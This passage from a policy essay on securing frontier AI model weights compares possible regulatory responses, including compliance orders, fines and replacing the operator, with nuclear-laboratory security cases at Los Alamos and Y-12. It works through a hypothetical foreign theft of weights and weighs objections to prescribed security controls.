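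A government project could isolate its weights more strictly if it served only a few federal users. This is one of the better security arguments for public ownership. The argument would not apply to the public utility that Schneier and Sanders want, because that utility would have to handle as many outside requests as a private service.

A thief who copies weights may leave no sign, so tests before a theft are more useful than penalties afterwards. Inspectors could try to copy a dummy file the size of the weights out of the developer's network and see whether anyone notices. At Los Alamos, trying to copy a file to a portable drive would have exposed the open ports.

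A new operator would have to keep most of the developer's engineers, as LANS and Triad kept the staff at Los Alamos, and would probably inherit their habits. AI engineers also have more alternative employers than Los Alamos staff do. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave over lower pay, but they could take secret techniques to private competitors. Regulators would depend on the developer's engineers to explain how its systems work. They could depend on them less by testing results, but would still need experts to design the tests.

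Such experts are scarce. Mitch and colleagues report that the office enforcing the federal health-privacy law lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 and at one point had only 60. It oversees more than a million organisations. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so a small, skilled inspectorate might be enough. Replacing the operator would not remove the need for inspectors, because they would have to inspect the new operator too.

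### A hypothetical theft

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) considers what the government could do if a foreign state stole a powerful model's weights from an American developer. The following version of that scenario adds a fault like the one at Y-12.

In January, the software that flags large outgoing transfers stops working on one of a developer's computing clusters. Staff record the fault and have an engineer read the logs once a week instead. Managers put off the repair because a training run is due. In June, a foreign intelligence service uses a contractor's password to copy the weights in small pieces over several weeks. The developer learns of the theft from an outside tip in July.

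No response can get the copy back. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, but that would stop only the company's own copy. The government can still try to protect the next model. The nuclear cases suggest how long each response would take:

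| Response | Nuclear case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The operator repairs the fault itself | Y-12 cameras, 2012 | Days after the break-in |
| Compliance order | Los Alamos, 2006 to 2009 | Nine months from discovery to the order; 27 months to certified completion |
| Fine | Los Alamos, 2006 to 2007 | Nine months from discovery to the proposed fine; 14 months to settlement |
| New operator | Y-12, 2012 to 2014 | 23 months after the break-in, with the competition already under way |
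| New operator | Los Alamos, 2003 to 2006 | 37 months from the announcement |

The developer would probably fix the broken software within days once it was under scrutiny. A compliance order could also require it to look for similar faults elsewhere, repair them by a fixed date and stop relying on weekly log checks. If the law already gave an agency this power, the agency could act much faster than the Energy Department did in 2007. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had drastic effects within weeks, and Mitch and colleagues would allow 30 days to fix a critical failure. A full review of the developer's security would take longer, perhaps as long as the 17 months LANS had. The agency would also have to check again later, since completing the 2007 order did not fix all the weaknesses at Los Alamos.

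A fine would take over a year if the developer contested it, and would not itself repair anything. In a later case at Los Alamos, NNSA proposed a fine about three years after investigators had established the violations. Daily penalties could speed up repairs, but mainly if the agency could impose them while the fault still existed. In this example, the developer would have fixed the software long before the government settled on an amount, so the fine would serve mostly as a warning to other developers.

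Replacing the operator would be the slowest option. The government would have to take over the company or its data centre, probably against opposition in court, before it could choose a new operator. Schneier and Sanders say that frontier models lose their value within months, so three years later the stolen model would be out of date, and the outgoing management would have trained several newer ones. The handover could itself weaken security, as it did at Livermore, and the engineers who had put off the repair might well stay on.

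The government could change who runs security more quickly than it could replace the whole operator. NNSA put the Y-12 guards under the plant's operator about a month after the break-in. An agency with similar power over AI companies might order a developer to hand its monitoring to another security company. That would help if the monitoring staff had been careless, but here the managers had postponed the repair.

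Only prescribed controls with regular testing could have prevented this theft. A rule could have required the developer to repair the software within a few days or disconnect the cluster. An inspector who tried to copy out a test file between January and June would probably have found the fault, if the test included that cluster and the weekly log check.

### Objections to prescribed controls

Rules can go out of date faster than agencies revise them. Mitch and colleagues cite the federal programme for securing chemical plants, whose cybersecurity guidance went more than a decade without an update and was no longer relevant to some of the plants. AI changes faster than chemical plants, and a threshold based on training computation could age especially quickly as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount.

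Regulators can reduce this problem by prescribing a result, such as stopping a skilled state attacker from copying weights, and letting the developer choose the method. But judging whether a developer has achieved the result takes more expertise than checking a list, and two inspectors may disagree. Mitch and colleagues therefore combine a fixed baseline with broader goals. This seems sensible for weights, because some precautions, such as requiring a second person to approve access, will not quickly become outdated. CISA also lost the power to enforce the chemical programme's rules when the programme's legal authority expired in 2023.

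Prescribed controls can also lead organisations to put compliance ahead of security. One expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations may treat the rules as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they finish. The nuclear record supports this worry, since LANS earned most of the fee tied to security targets in the year of the archivist's case. Automated tests do not necessarily help. In the payment-card industry, some scanners missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates.

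Dropping compliance checks would not solve this, though. When the Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, auditors later found that some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Outside checks of basic rules catch such neglect, and realistic test attacks can reveal weaknesses the rules don't cover. Inspectors would have to do both, and should give more weight to the attack results when they decide on penalties.

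Strict secrecy may also drive researchers away. A permanent version of the Commerce Department's restrictions on foreign nationals could push some of them to competitors abroad. Researchers who stayed might work more slowly if they needed approval for every experiment. The National Research Council had similar worries about security rules at the weapons laboratories.

The strength of this objection depends on what the rules restrict. Most researchers need to run and change a model, but few need to copy the complete weights out of the data centre. A limit on outgoing data applies to everyone regardless of nationality and leaves researchers free to discuss their work. Rules strict enough to stop them from discussing secret techniques would do much more to drive away a developer's staff and slow its research.
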